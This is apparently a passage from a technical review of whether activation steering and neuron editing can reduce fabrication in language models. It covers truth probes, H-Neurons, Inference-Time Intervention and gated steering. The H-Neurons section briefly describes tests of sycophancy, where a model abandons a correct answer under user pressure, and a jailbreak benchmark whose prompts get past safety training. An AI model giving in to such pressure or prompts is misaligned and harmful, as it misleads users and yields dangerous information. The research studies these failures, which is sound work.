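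total KL = m × (KL of the verb form) + (KL of the content)

where m is the original probability of all the paired words together. Once the designer has fixed how far the verb form should shift, the m term is the same for every candidate edit. Minimising the total therefore minimises the change in content. The off-target measure in the experiments is most of this content term as long as the paired words have a small share of the probability.

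The condition must hold for every edit considered, not just at the starting point. Wang and colleagues give an example in which it fails. Let the log-odds of one pair be t and those of another be 2t, where t is how far the edit has gone. At t = 0, both pairs have even odds, so the condition holds. At t = 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for one pair and 7.4 to 1 for the other, and the split no longer works.

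Fabrication does not fit this condition well. Verb forms come in fixed pairs, so one can list in advance the tokens that the edit should affect. Invented names cannot be listed this way, because a name such as "Lang", which is a fabrication in the harbour case, may be the correct answer to a different question. Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts would not affect their result, because using G can never do worse than treating all directions alike, whatever the concept. That is true of the total output change under the small-edit formula, but the theorem about other behaviour still depends on separability, which they have not shown for fabrication.

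### Protecting chosen readings or prompts

If the designer knows what must not change, the edit can include that as a requirement. Let each row of a matrix A be a reading of the activation worth preserving, such as a probe for the language of the text. The requirement is then

Aδ = 0

so that every protected reading is the same before and after. To find the shortest such edit, remove from w everything that would affect the protected readings. If Pw is what remains, then

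δ = −((w·h − τ) / ||Pw||²) Pw

The more the protected readings overlap with the probe, the longer the edit has to be. In the toy model, protecting the first number, A = (1, 0), requires the edit (0, −1.25), slightly longer than the original. Protecting the sum of the two numbers, A = (1, 1), requires (5, −5), seven times as long as the original. Protecting the probe's own direction, A = (3, 4), makes the edit impossible.

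| Requirement, besides lowering the score to 5 | Edit | Length | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest movement | (−0.60, −0.80) | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Least change in output | (−0.21, −1.10) | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| First number fixed | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Sum of the numbers fixed | (5, −5) | 7.07 | 62.5 |

The last KL value is far outside the range where the approximation is reliable, but the edit is clearly bad. Each independent protected reading also removes one direction the edit can move in. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and 4,000 such readings, only 96 independent directions remain, and these may have little to do with fabrication.

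AlphaSteer, a method for making models refuse harmful requests, protects a set of prompts instead of a set of readings. It computes the edit from the current activation h as Δh, where Δ is a learned matrix. *AlphaSteer* (2025) requires ΔH = 0, where the columns of H are activations from a sample of harmless prompts. The edit is therefore zero for those activations and any linear combination of them, but this constraint does not limit it elsewhere. The version tested in *PatchBench* (2026), a study of collateral damage, used a sample from two datasets, Alpaca and COCONOT. For fabrication, the equivalent sample would be questions that the model already answers correctly, and it would have to include obscure ones because those correct answers are most at risk.

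### Editing few places

An edit can also be minimal in the sense of touching few parts of the model. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, look for edits that are effective, faithful and minimal. An effective edit makes the right answer beat a given wrong one, and does the opposite when its sign is reversed. A faithful edit, in their sense, leaves unrelated tokens alone, which has nothing to do with agreement with a document. A minimal edit changes activations in only a few places. They combine these into one objective:

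effectiveness − λ_F × (KL divergence) − λ_M × (sum of the absolute edit parameters)

The weights λ_F and λ_M set how much effectiveness the designer will give up for the other two. The KL term covers all the tokens, including the two competing answers, so it always penalizes an edit for changing the answer. FishBack's off-target measure avoids this by leaving out the target words.

Stoehr and colleagues multiply the existing activation at each place by a single learned number instead of adding a vector to it. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, this takes 912 numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a separate vector at every place. On two simple tasks, one of them about national capitals, scaling was about as effective and faithful as adding vectors. The vectors did better on the training prompts but lost much of that advantage on new ones, probably because they had so many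 more numbers to fit. An edit with few parameters can still be large, since a multiplier of zero deletes everything the model has computed at that place.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, therefore sets separate limits on the different kinds of disruption. An edit qualifies only if it meets three tolerances:

relative error in reaching the target ≤ ε

average change on off-target prompts ≤ d

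average squared size of the edit ≤ κ

Among the edits that qualify, Zhang favors those that use few sites and little movement. The method finds candidates with a linear approximation, adjusts their strengths together, and then runs the complete model to check the tolerances. That run matters because it includes everything the later layers do to the edit. But the result holds only on average for the prompts in the check. If d is 0.01 and there are 1,000 off-target prompts, an edit could leave 999 of them untouched, produce a divergence of 10 on the last one, and still pass. Zhang calls the experiments exploratory, and none of the four tasks measures fabrication.

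### Unchanged results on stated tests

For someone using the model, the relevant question is whether it still does its other jobs. This suggests a definition based on test scores. Choose a set of tests and a loss budget b for each, then require

score before − score after ≤ b

on every test, together with the desired fall in fabrication. For instance, a developer might accept a loss of one point on arithmetic and two on reading comprehension, but none on refusing dangerous requests. This is the definition that the fourth premise needs. The others are useful for designing edits, but none of them implies it.

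The main reason is that later layers transform the edit. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the toy model outputs max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1.5). At the original activation, (2, 1), its output is zero and small changes to the activation leave it at zero, so it contributes nothing to the Fisher matrix. The shortest edit also leaves it at zero. The edit predicted to change the output least raises it to about 0.39, and the edit that protects the first number raises it to 0.75. If later layers depend heavily on this neuron, the shortest edit is the safest of the three, although it had the highest predicted KL divergence. With a different neuron, the order could be different.

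An edit can also have its main effect several tokens later. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each step. They then altered the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model computed the next step from the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. Checking that an edit leaves the current word unchanged is therefore a poor way to predict its effect on what the model writes next.

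Keeping the KL divergence between the original and edited models very small would protect test scores. Let K be this divergence over complete replies to a prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a correct reply can change by at most √(K/2). To guarantee a loss of no more than one percentage point, K must be at most 0.0002. Since K adds up over the tokens of a reply, a 200-token answer allows an average of about one millionth per token. This is a worst-case bound, and much of the divergence in practice may come from harmless changes of wording. This limit also can't apply to the prompts that the edit is meant to fix, because replacing a confident "Peter Lang" with "I don't know" is a large change.

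Whether an edit stays within the budget also depends on which tests the developer picks. Cheng and Amo Alonso measured side effects by perplexity and left benchmark scores to future work, but a fluent falsehood can have low perplexity. Jana and colleagues used four general benchmarks for image models, which give better evidence that abilities survive, but only for the abilities they test. Huang recommends measuring faithfulness, correctness, informativeness and coverage separately. In the harbour case, an edit that replaces "Dunne" with "Okello" would pass a test of current facts but fail a test of faithfulness to the article.

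The tests must also be large enough to detect the damage. If an edit breaks 1% of previously correct answers, a random sample of 100 of them has a 37% chance of including no broken ones. A sample of 1,000 has about the same chance of missing damage to one answer in a thousand.

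## Whether a separate tendency to fabricate exists inside the model

The first premise in the case for steering is that fabrication leaves a distinct trace in the model's activations. Researchers looking for this trace make three claims of different strengths. The prediction claim is that an internal signal predicts whether an answer will be false. The control claim is that changing this signal changes how often the model fabricates. The location claim is that the signal is confined to particular units, such as a few dozen neurons.

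Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose fifty neurons all carry noisy copies of the same error signal. A classifier that reads any one of them predicts errors well, but its accuracy doesn't show where the signal is located, because any of the other 49 would have worked as well. Deleting the chosen neuron may also change nothing, since later layers can still read the remaining copies. Huang therefore treats a readable truth signal as only a candidate place to intervene.

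### Truth directions

The best-known evidence for an internal truth signal comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which recorded activations in Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the end of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Its simplest probe uses a direction θ, computed like a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The probe labels a new statement true if its activation points far enough along θ. The same direction can therefore be used both to read the model's activations and to edit them.

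In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested how much of this transfer a classifier could achieve from wording alone. The classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. Transfer was much worse when Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on "x is larger than y" and tested it on "x is smaller than y". That probe scored 0.07 on the 13B model and 0.55 on the 70B model. A score of 0.07 means the probe was almost always backwards, as it would be if it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger. Training on both kinds of comparison helps remove such shortcuts.

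A probe could also seem to detect truth by tracking how probable a statement is as text, since true statements are often more probable. This correlation fails for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where true statements are improbable, so the truth direction must represent more than plausibility.

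They also tested whether adding a direction, θ, to the activations at the end of a false statement would make the model label it TRUE instead of FALSE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statement TRUE as confidently as it would a true one. On the 13B model, a direction built from statements about cities scored 0.77, and 0.90 for the reverse, making the model label true statements FALSE. A direction built from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 respectively, even though it is a poor guide to truth in general, so a direction can change a model's labels without being a reliable measure of truth.

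This is limited evidence about fabrication, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose facts that the models very likely knew and had the models judge finished statements. A model that reads "Denver is in Vietnam" has information in memory that contradicts it, whereas a model that writes "Peter Lang" may have no information about the harbour master. Misconceptions are also a problem, because *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that these probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. It found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and it did not settle whether models use them when they answer.

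There is a plausible reason for such directions to exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Keeping track of which kind of text it was reading helped the model predict later tokens. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. A signal that arises this way reflects whether the text so far is true or false, and need not cause the model to fabricate.

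### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A second line of work looks for signs that the model recognises what a question is about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these directions, which are called features.

They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each feature they then computed

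separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

and kept the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. The resulting feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men". A matching feature, found with the sign reversed, responds to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the 2B chat model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced them slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model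 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The edits were large, with vectors about twice as long as the activations they modified.

Some attention heads fetch stored facts by attending to the name, and adding the "unknown" feature makes them attend to it less. This interferes with recall as well as encouraging refusal, which may be why the edit affects answers about famous players. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a related account of Claude, in which the model declines by default and recognising a name suppresses that default.

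These features have predictive value and control abstention, but they track familiarity. A model may recognise a port and still not know who runs it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more specific signal by setting aside refusals and comparing right answers with wrong ones. The best feature in an earlier 2B Gemma chat model separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. It also responds to sentences such as one reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general. This is closer to the evidence required for the first premise, but the feature could still reflect familiarity if the right answers were about better-known things than the wrong ones.

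### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim to have found the source of hallucination. They had the model answer many questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, ten times each, using random sampling so that the answers could vary. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without saying "I don't know". This excluded errors that depended on chance in the sampling. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, such as a name, and left out filler like "The answer is".

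Next they measured how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to its layer's output. For neuron j at token t,

contribution = ||output of neuron j at t|| / ||output of the whole feed-forward block at t||

They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. A classifier then had to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from all other tokens, including the answer tokens of right responses. This makes the classifier less likely to select neurons that respond to factual claims in general or to ordinary grammar.

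The classifier was a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves only a few neurons. Those with positive weights are the H-Neurons, which make up less than 0.1% of all neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. So if suppressing the H-Neurons does little harm on TriviaQA, that is partly because the selection method favoured this result.

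The table gives detection accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in parentheses. NQ-Open is another general-knowledge test and BioASQ is a biomedical one. The last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
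| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, the selected neurons beat the random ones by 7 to 20 points in every model. This is good evidence that the selected neurons predict wrong answers, and the biomedical results show that they do so beyond trivia. Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the base versions of the models, before chat training, and the classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance. The signal therefore seems to come from pretraining.

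The results on invented entities are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues report that the selected neurons consistently outperform random ones across all models and settings, but in Llama-3.1-8B the selected neurons scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and chance. In Mistral-7B, random neurons alone reached 80.9%. An acceptable reply about a made-up medicine is presumably a refusal or a correction, which is worded differently from a confident answer, so many sets of neurons might be able to distinguish the two. The high scores on invented entities may therefore be weaker evidence of a fabrication signal than they seem.

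Even the classifier with the best TriviaQA result would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because the test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If it is 83.6% accurate on both right and wrong answers, and 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it would flag about 84 of the wrong answers but also about 148 of the 900 right ones.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether H-Neurons control the model's behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied each one's activation by a number between 0 and 3, where 0 removes the neuron's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged and 3 triples it. They hypothesized that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, in which a model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety, so they used four tests that mainly measured over-compliance rather than factual accuracy.

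| Test | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | The question has a false premise, for example that cats have feathers | Answering without correcting it |
| FaithEval | A supplied passage contradicts known facts | Giving the passage's answer |
| Sycophancy | The user doubts a correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | One of 390 harmful questions, in a prompt designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

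Compliance generally rose on all four tests as the multiplier increased, and more steeply in the smaller models. The average slopes were between about 2.4 and 3.0. If these are percentage points per unit of the multiplier, raising it from 0 (removal) to 3 (tripling) adds only seven to nine points. On the sycophancy test, however, Gemma-3-4B first became more compliant and then less. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range.

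The FaithEval result is not clearly an improvement, because the benchmark counts the answers that Gao and colleagues call compliance as correct. Suppressing the neurons makes the model less likely to accept a false passage, but also less faithful to the passage.

None of the four tests measures how often a model invents answers to ordinary questions. FalseQA comes closest, since a model has to invent details to describe a cat's feathers. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that better methods would have to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

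### A re-examination on two small models

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma. The classifiers still predicted hallucinations, using at most nine of 348,160 neurons. The AUROC for Gemma was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma was a little lower on each.

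The findings about location were not reliable. A penalty on absolute weights is known to lead to arbitrary selection among features that carry the same information. For example, given readings from two thermometers in the same room, a model fitted with this penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice. Cavus and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

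They first measured how strongly each of 22 selected Gemma neurons correlated with all the neurons that the classifier had rejected. Nineteen had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one rejected neuron. Then they repeated the selection on resampled training data. The average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 corresponds to about six in common. Finally, they used a different penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons. Only one of ten, two of eight and none of four originally selected neurons were still among the top-ranked.

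No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Yet the TriviaQA classifier reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, which suggests that the useful signal is spread over many neurons and that each selection picks up a few of them. The same study found a neuron in layer 16 that recurred across datasets and models, but did not test that neuron in isolation.

The results for control are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. The table shows the share of answers judged correct across 500 questions and five random seeds.

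| | Unmodified | H-Neurons removed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% as confirming a causal effect. The drop is 12 answers in 500, but intervening on random neurons lowered the score by seven, so only five are specific to the H-Neurons. Their significance test compares removal with the unmodified model, not with the random neurons. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, although one might expect removal and doubling to have opposite effects. Cavus and colleagues did not test general abilities, so ordinary damage to the model could explain the whole drop.

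But the judge counts a refusal as incorrect, so the drop in accuracy could come from abstentions that replaced lucky guesses rather than from more fabrication. Cavus and colleagues also used a fixed penalty instead of choosing one that preserved TriviaQA performance, which may be why the neurons they selected were less safe to remove.

### Neurons for invented references

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested control directly on factual accuracy in their study of made-up citations, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for computer science references from memory and checked each part of every reference against a database and the web. They then looked for neurons associated with errors in each part separately, using the same contribution score as Gao and colleagues. To keep the selection stable, they repeated it on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons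 chosen more than 60% of the time. No neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels.

| Part of the reference | Unmodified | Its own neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy improved for titles and authors, fell for years and venues, and hardly changed for DOIs, the codes that identify publications. Each condition had about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Removing the title neurons also raised year accuracy to 54.5%, higher than removing the year neurons did. Removing a few random neurons out of 1.77 million cut title accuracy by 16 points, which makes gains of six points hard to trust.

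Chen and colleagues consider amplification the clearest evidence of a causal link. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced correct titles to 4.7%, correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%. This looks more like a general breakdown than a specific increase in invented titles. As a control, they removed random neurons but did not amplify them, so it is unclear what amplifying other neurons by the same amount would have done.

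Their probes are more informative about whether fabrication is a single tendency. A probe trained to detect errors in one part of a reference had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. If one mechanism produced all the fabrications, a probe for false authors should also have worked to some extent on false titles. The probes may have learned features specific to names or numbers and missed an underlying common signal. Still, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) likewise found that neuron-based classifiers lose most of their predictive power when transferred between unrelated fields.

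### Over-compliance or missing knowledge

Several groups, using different models and methods, can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance by reading a model's activations. The claim that this information is located in specific neurons fails, at least for H-Neurons, because many other neurons carry much the same information. The evidence only partly supports the claim that editing a model can control fabrication. Edits can make a model decline more often or accept fewer false premises, but these experiments don't show that edits reliably reduce invented answers when the model answers the same share of questions.

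It is also uncertain what the classifiers predict. Gao and colleagues believe it is over-compliance, and the best argument for this is that such different behaviours change together when they scale the neurons. Missing knowledge can't explain why a model abandons a correct answer or helps with a harmful request, so scaling neurons that represented only gaps in memory would probably not affect either behaviour.

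The training data suggest otherwise, because the model tried to answer in all 2,000 cases. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that it got wrong by declining. The model was therefore equally willing to answer in both groups, which differed in whether it had the right answer available. A classifier trained on this contrast can learn to detect missing knowledge, an obscure subject or hesitation, but it can't learn to tell answering from declining, because it has no examples of declining. The model may also have stored the facts in some of the always-wrong cases, since Kim, Gal and colleagues found that rewording a question can bring out an answer that the original wording did not.

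Missing knowledge therefore better explains what the H-Neuron classifier detects, while over-compliance better describes what happens when Gao and colleagues scale the neurons. Both can be right, because a neuron can respond to one thing and influence another. A fairer test of over-compliance would use equally obscure questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and compare those it tries to answer against those it declines. Testing the first premise also requires comparing wrong answers with equally obscure correct ones. Neither the H-Neuron experiments nor the entity experiments match their examples in this way.

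The direction in which to steer depends on which explanation is right. If a signal represents pressure to comply, suppressing it should make the model decline more. But if it indicates that the model lacks knowledge, suppressing it could make the model fabricate more, just as removing the "unknown" direction made Gemma less willing to decline. Gao and colleagues' FalseQA results favour suppression for questions with false premises. For ordinary questions, the right direction is still unclear because the accuracy score in the September re-examination combines wrong answers with abstentions.

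## Steering an answer while it is being written

Most methods for steering a model as it writes build on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), introduced by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They found that probes on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, could tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA about 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote a true answer. They take this as a sign that the model has information it doesn't use. The gap exaggerates the point, because a probe would be right half the time by guessing, and a model writing freely would not. But it suggests finding where activations separate true answers from false ones and pushing the activations towards the true side.

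### How Inference-Time Intervention works

ITI edits the outputs of individual attention heads before they join the running total.

1. Collect examples. TruthfulQA lists several true and several false answers to each of its 817 questions, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs of question and answer. The model reads each pair, and the program records what every head outputs at the last token.
2. Rank the heads. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, train a probe on four fifths of the pairs and test it on the rest. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, reaches 83.3%. Keep the top 48.
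3. Find a direction for each chosen head. Subtract its average output for false answers from its average for true ones and scale the result to length 1. Call this θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the head's output along θ.
4. Steer. At every token the model writes, replace each chosen head's output x with

x' = x + ασθ

The main result used α = 20, which shifted each head's output by 20 standard deviations. Because the shift never changes, one can add it to the model's stored constants in advance, so it adds almost no computation when the model runs.

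On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the main TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Li and colleagues compute this score by multiplying the share of true replies by the share of informative ones, which can exceed the share of replies that are both. For the unmodified LLaMA-33B in Chuang and colleagues' DoLa tests, the product would be 43.1%, but only 31.7% of replies were both true and informative.

With ITI, true replies rose from 31.6% to 45.1%, while informative replies fell only from about 96.5% to 93.8%. If every uninformative reply was a true abstention, selective error (the share of answers that were wrong) fell from 71% to 59%. Most of the gain therefore came from better answers, though most answers were still wrong.

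Steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 8.7 to 11.1. The side effects were larger on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA. True replies rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but informative ones fell from about 93% to 84% and perplexity doubled. Raising α further makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often.

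The choice of heads and the choice of direction both affected the result. Editing every head gave a score of only 35.4%, and using the probe's own weights as the direction gave 34.8%. Random directions gave 31.2%, barely above the unmodified model. A stricter control would use random pushes that change the model's predictions as much as ITI does, because the ones tested hardly changed them (a KL divergence of 0.02, compared with 0.27 for ITI).

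### Why a fixed vector also moves correct answers

Contrastive activation addition is a simpler design. It uses pairs of examples, one with the wanted behaviour and one without, and averages the differences between their activations to get a steering vector. It then adds this vector to the residual stream, the running total that each layer updates, at every token after the prompt (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, *Steering When Necessary*, 2025). If both examples in a pair share a question, the question's subject cancels out of the vector, but differences in length or tone remain.

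Both methods push the model equally hard whether it is about to write the correct name, "Okello", or the wrong one, "Peter Lang". In ITI, the push is also much larger than the difference it is meant to correct. If the probe's outputs for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 83.3% implies that their averages are less than two standard deviations apart. A shift of 20 standard deviations moves both groups far past where true answers normally lie. Whether the model still gives a correct answer then depends on how the later layers respond and on how much more probable that answer was than the alternatives before the push.

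Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA2-7B-chat. The last column is calculated here, again treating every uninformative reply as a true abstention.

| LLaMA2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA | True | Informative | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.8% | 99.5% | 33.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 71.6% | 83.8% | 33.9% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 6.8% |

Contrastive activation addition reduced the share of false replies from 33% to 28%, but declining the same number of questions at random would have worked equally well. ITI made the answers much more accurate but eliminated almost a fifth of the informative replies. Cheng and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method, so more careful tuning might narrow the difference.

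### Deciding when to steer

A gate can spare correct answers by switching the push off when the model doesn't need it. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built two gates for questions about hospital records. One responds to false claims in the user's message and the other to pressure to change an answer. Each has its own steering direction:

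x' = x + αsρσv

Here v is the direction and s is the gate's reading, between 0 and 1. The factor ρ fades after the first few tokens, so the push acts only on the opening of the reply. The other symbols mean the same as in ITI.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient's record lists her under the hospital's general Medicine service. When a user asks which service she is under, the model answers plainly, with both gates at 0.00. If the user insists that it is Endocrinology, the first gate is at 0.78 and the model keeps to the record.

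Tripathi and colleagues derive the directions from 140 training pairs for each behaviour. Each pair contains two replies to the same record and question, one faithful and one that gives in. They rank heads by probe accuracy, as in ITI, but then keep only those whose removal changes the behaviour. They look for the smallest α that changes the behaviour while the text still passes automatic checks for fluency and medical soundness.

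They tested the method on 200 reconstructed discharge summaries with two Google models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Another language model judged the replies. In 600 conversations with a persistent user, the unsteered MedGemma gave in 570 times. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 of those cases. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, but each new model needs its own heads, directions and strengths.

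A model that holds out longer may still give in eventually, and neither how long it holds out nor whether it ever gives in measures fabrication. What the paper calls hallucination is mostly agreement with a false claim the user has made. The gates also read only the user's latest message. In the harbour case, they might open for "The harbour master is Peter Lang, isn't he?", but they would stay closed for "Who is the harbour master?", where the model itself supplies the invented name.

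A gate must check the answer as it is written to catch a fabrication that begins there. Cheng and colleagues do this with probes on 24 attention heads. After each token, they average the probes' estimates of the probability that the text so far is untruthful. If this average, p, exceeds a threshold β of 0.4 to 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens and the model rewrites them with steering on. The steering strength is αp, so it increases with p.

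The deletion is essential because once a model has written "The harbour master is Peter", steering can do little except change the surname. The combined TruthfulQA score was 80.6% with deletion, compared with 76.1% for ITI, but 62.1% without deletion, which is below the unsteered model's 66.5%.

The gate's advantage over ITI came from keeping some answers that ITI would have suppressed, without making the answers more accurate. With backtracking, 93.9% of replies were true and 85.8% were informative, which gives a selective error of 7.1%, about the same as ITI's 6.8%. A second version, which replaces the trained probes with the average activations for true and false answers, kept 95.0% of replies informative but had a selective error of about 12%.

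Cheng and colleagues also tried using the question alone to decide whether to steer, and the score fell to 72.6%. Their probes gave most TruthfulQA questions a truthfulness value between 0.3 and 0.5, too narrow a range to separate the risky ones. Nguyen and colleagues could predict from the end of a question whether a model would answer, but it seems much harder to predict at that point whether the answer will be right.

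The evidence for varying the strength is mixed. A fixed strength, applied only to flagged replies, scored 82.1% on written answers, slightly better than the variable strength, but did worse on the multiple-choice version of the test. The score dropped sharply at a threshold of 0.6. Missed errors are a more likely explanation than the excessive intervention Cheng and colleagues suggest, because a higher threshold triggers steering less often.

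Each correction adds ten tokens, which is little in a long reply but can mean starting over in a one-sentence reply. Huang argues that comparisons with backtracking should allow every method the same number of tokens or the same time, because a method that can revisit an error gets a chance that the others don't. A fair comparison here would let ITI rewrite the same flagged passages.

### Choosing a direction for each question

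A gate controls when the model is steered but not the direction of steering. One direction may not suit every error, since correcting a popular misconception requires a different change from withholding an invented date. Chen and colleagues' work on citations also suggests this, because their probes for false authors were nearly useless at detecting false titles.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, choose both the heads and the direction anew for each question. For every training question and every head, they first measure how well the head separates true answers from false ones:

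separation = ||μ⁺ − μ⁻||² / (s⁺ + s⁻)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the head's average outputs for the true and false answers, and s⁺ and s⁻ measure how widely those outputs vary. A small network learns to predict this number from the head's activation, so that the method can pick 48 heads for a new question whose answer it doesn't have. A second network adjusts the average direction to suit the question. Its training favours adjustments that rank true answers above false ones, and the best reference answer above the other true ones.

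On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the combined score rose from 62.0% to 85.1%. The share of true replies rose from 69.5% to 89.6% and the share of informative ones from 89.2% to 95.0%, so selective error fell from about 34% to 11% while coverage increased. None of the fixed vectors above both reduced selective error and increased coverage. Across eight other models, the combined score rose by an average of 24.4 points.

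Most of the gain came from adjusting the direction, which alone gave 83.3%, compared with 74.2% from choosing the heads alone. When Liao and colleagues used one average vector for every question, steering ITI's heads gave 69.0% and steering random heads gave 65.8%. Random heads produced over half of ITI's improvement, which fits the evidence that many components carry copies of the same signal.

The method requires answers graded for truth, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule it out for questions whose answers nobody can verify. Its networks are also trained on one half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other, so the test uses the same kind of trick question as the training. They describe the added running time as modest and smaller than that of two other adaptive methods.

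Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, combine a direction for each question with a gate. They take the difference between the activations for a good and a bad answer to each training question and sort these differences into clusters. The average of each cluster serves as a ready-made correction. For a new question, the vector is

v = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Ub

where the cⱼ are the ready-made corrections and the aⱼ are weights that depend on the question and add up to 1. The term Ub is a small adjustment along the main directions in which the differences vary.

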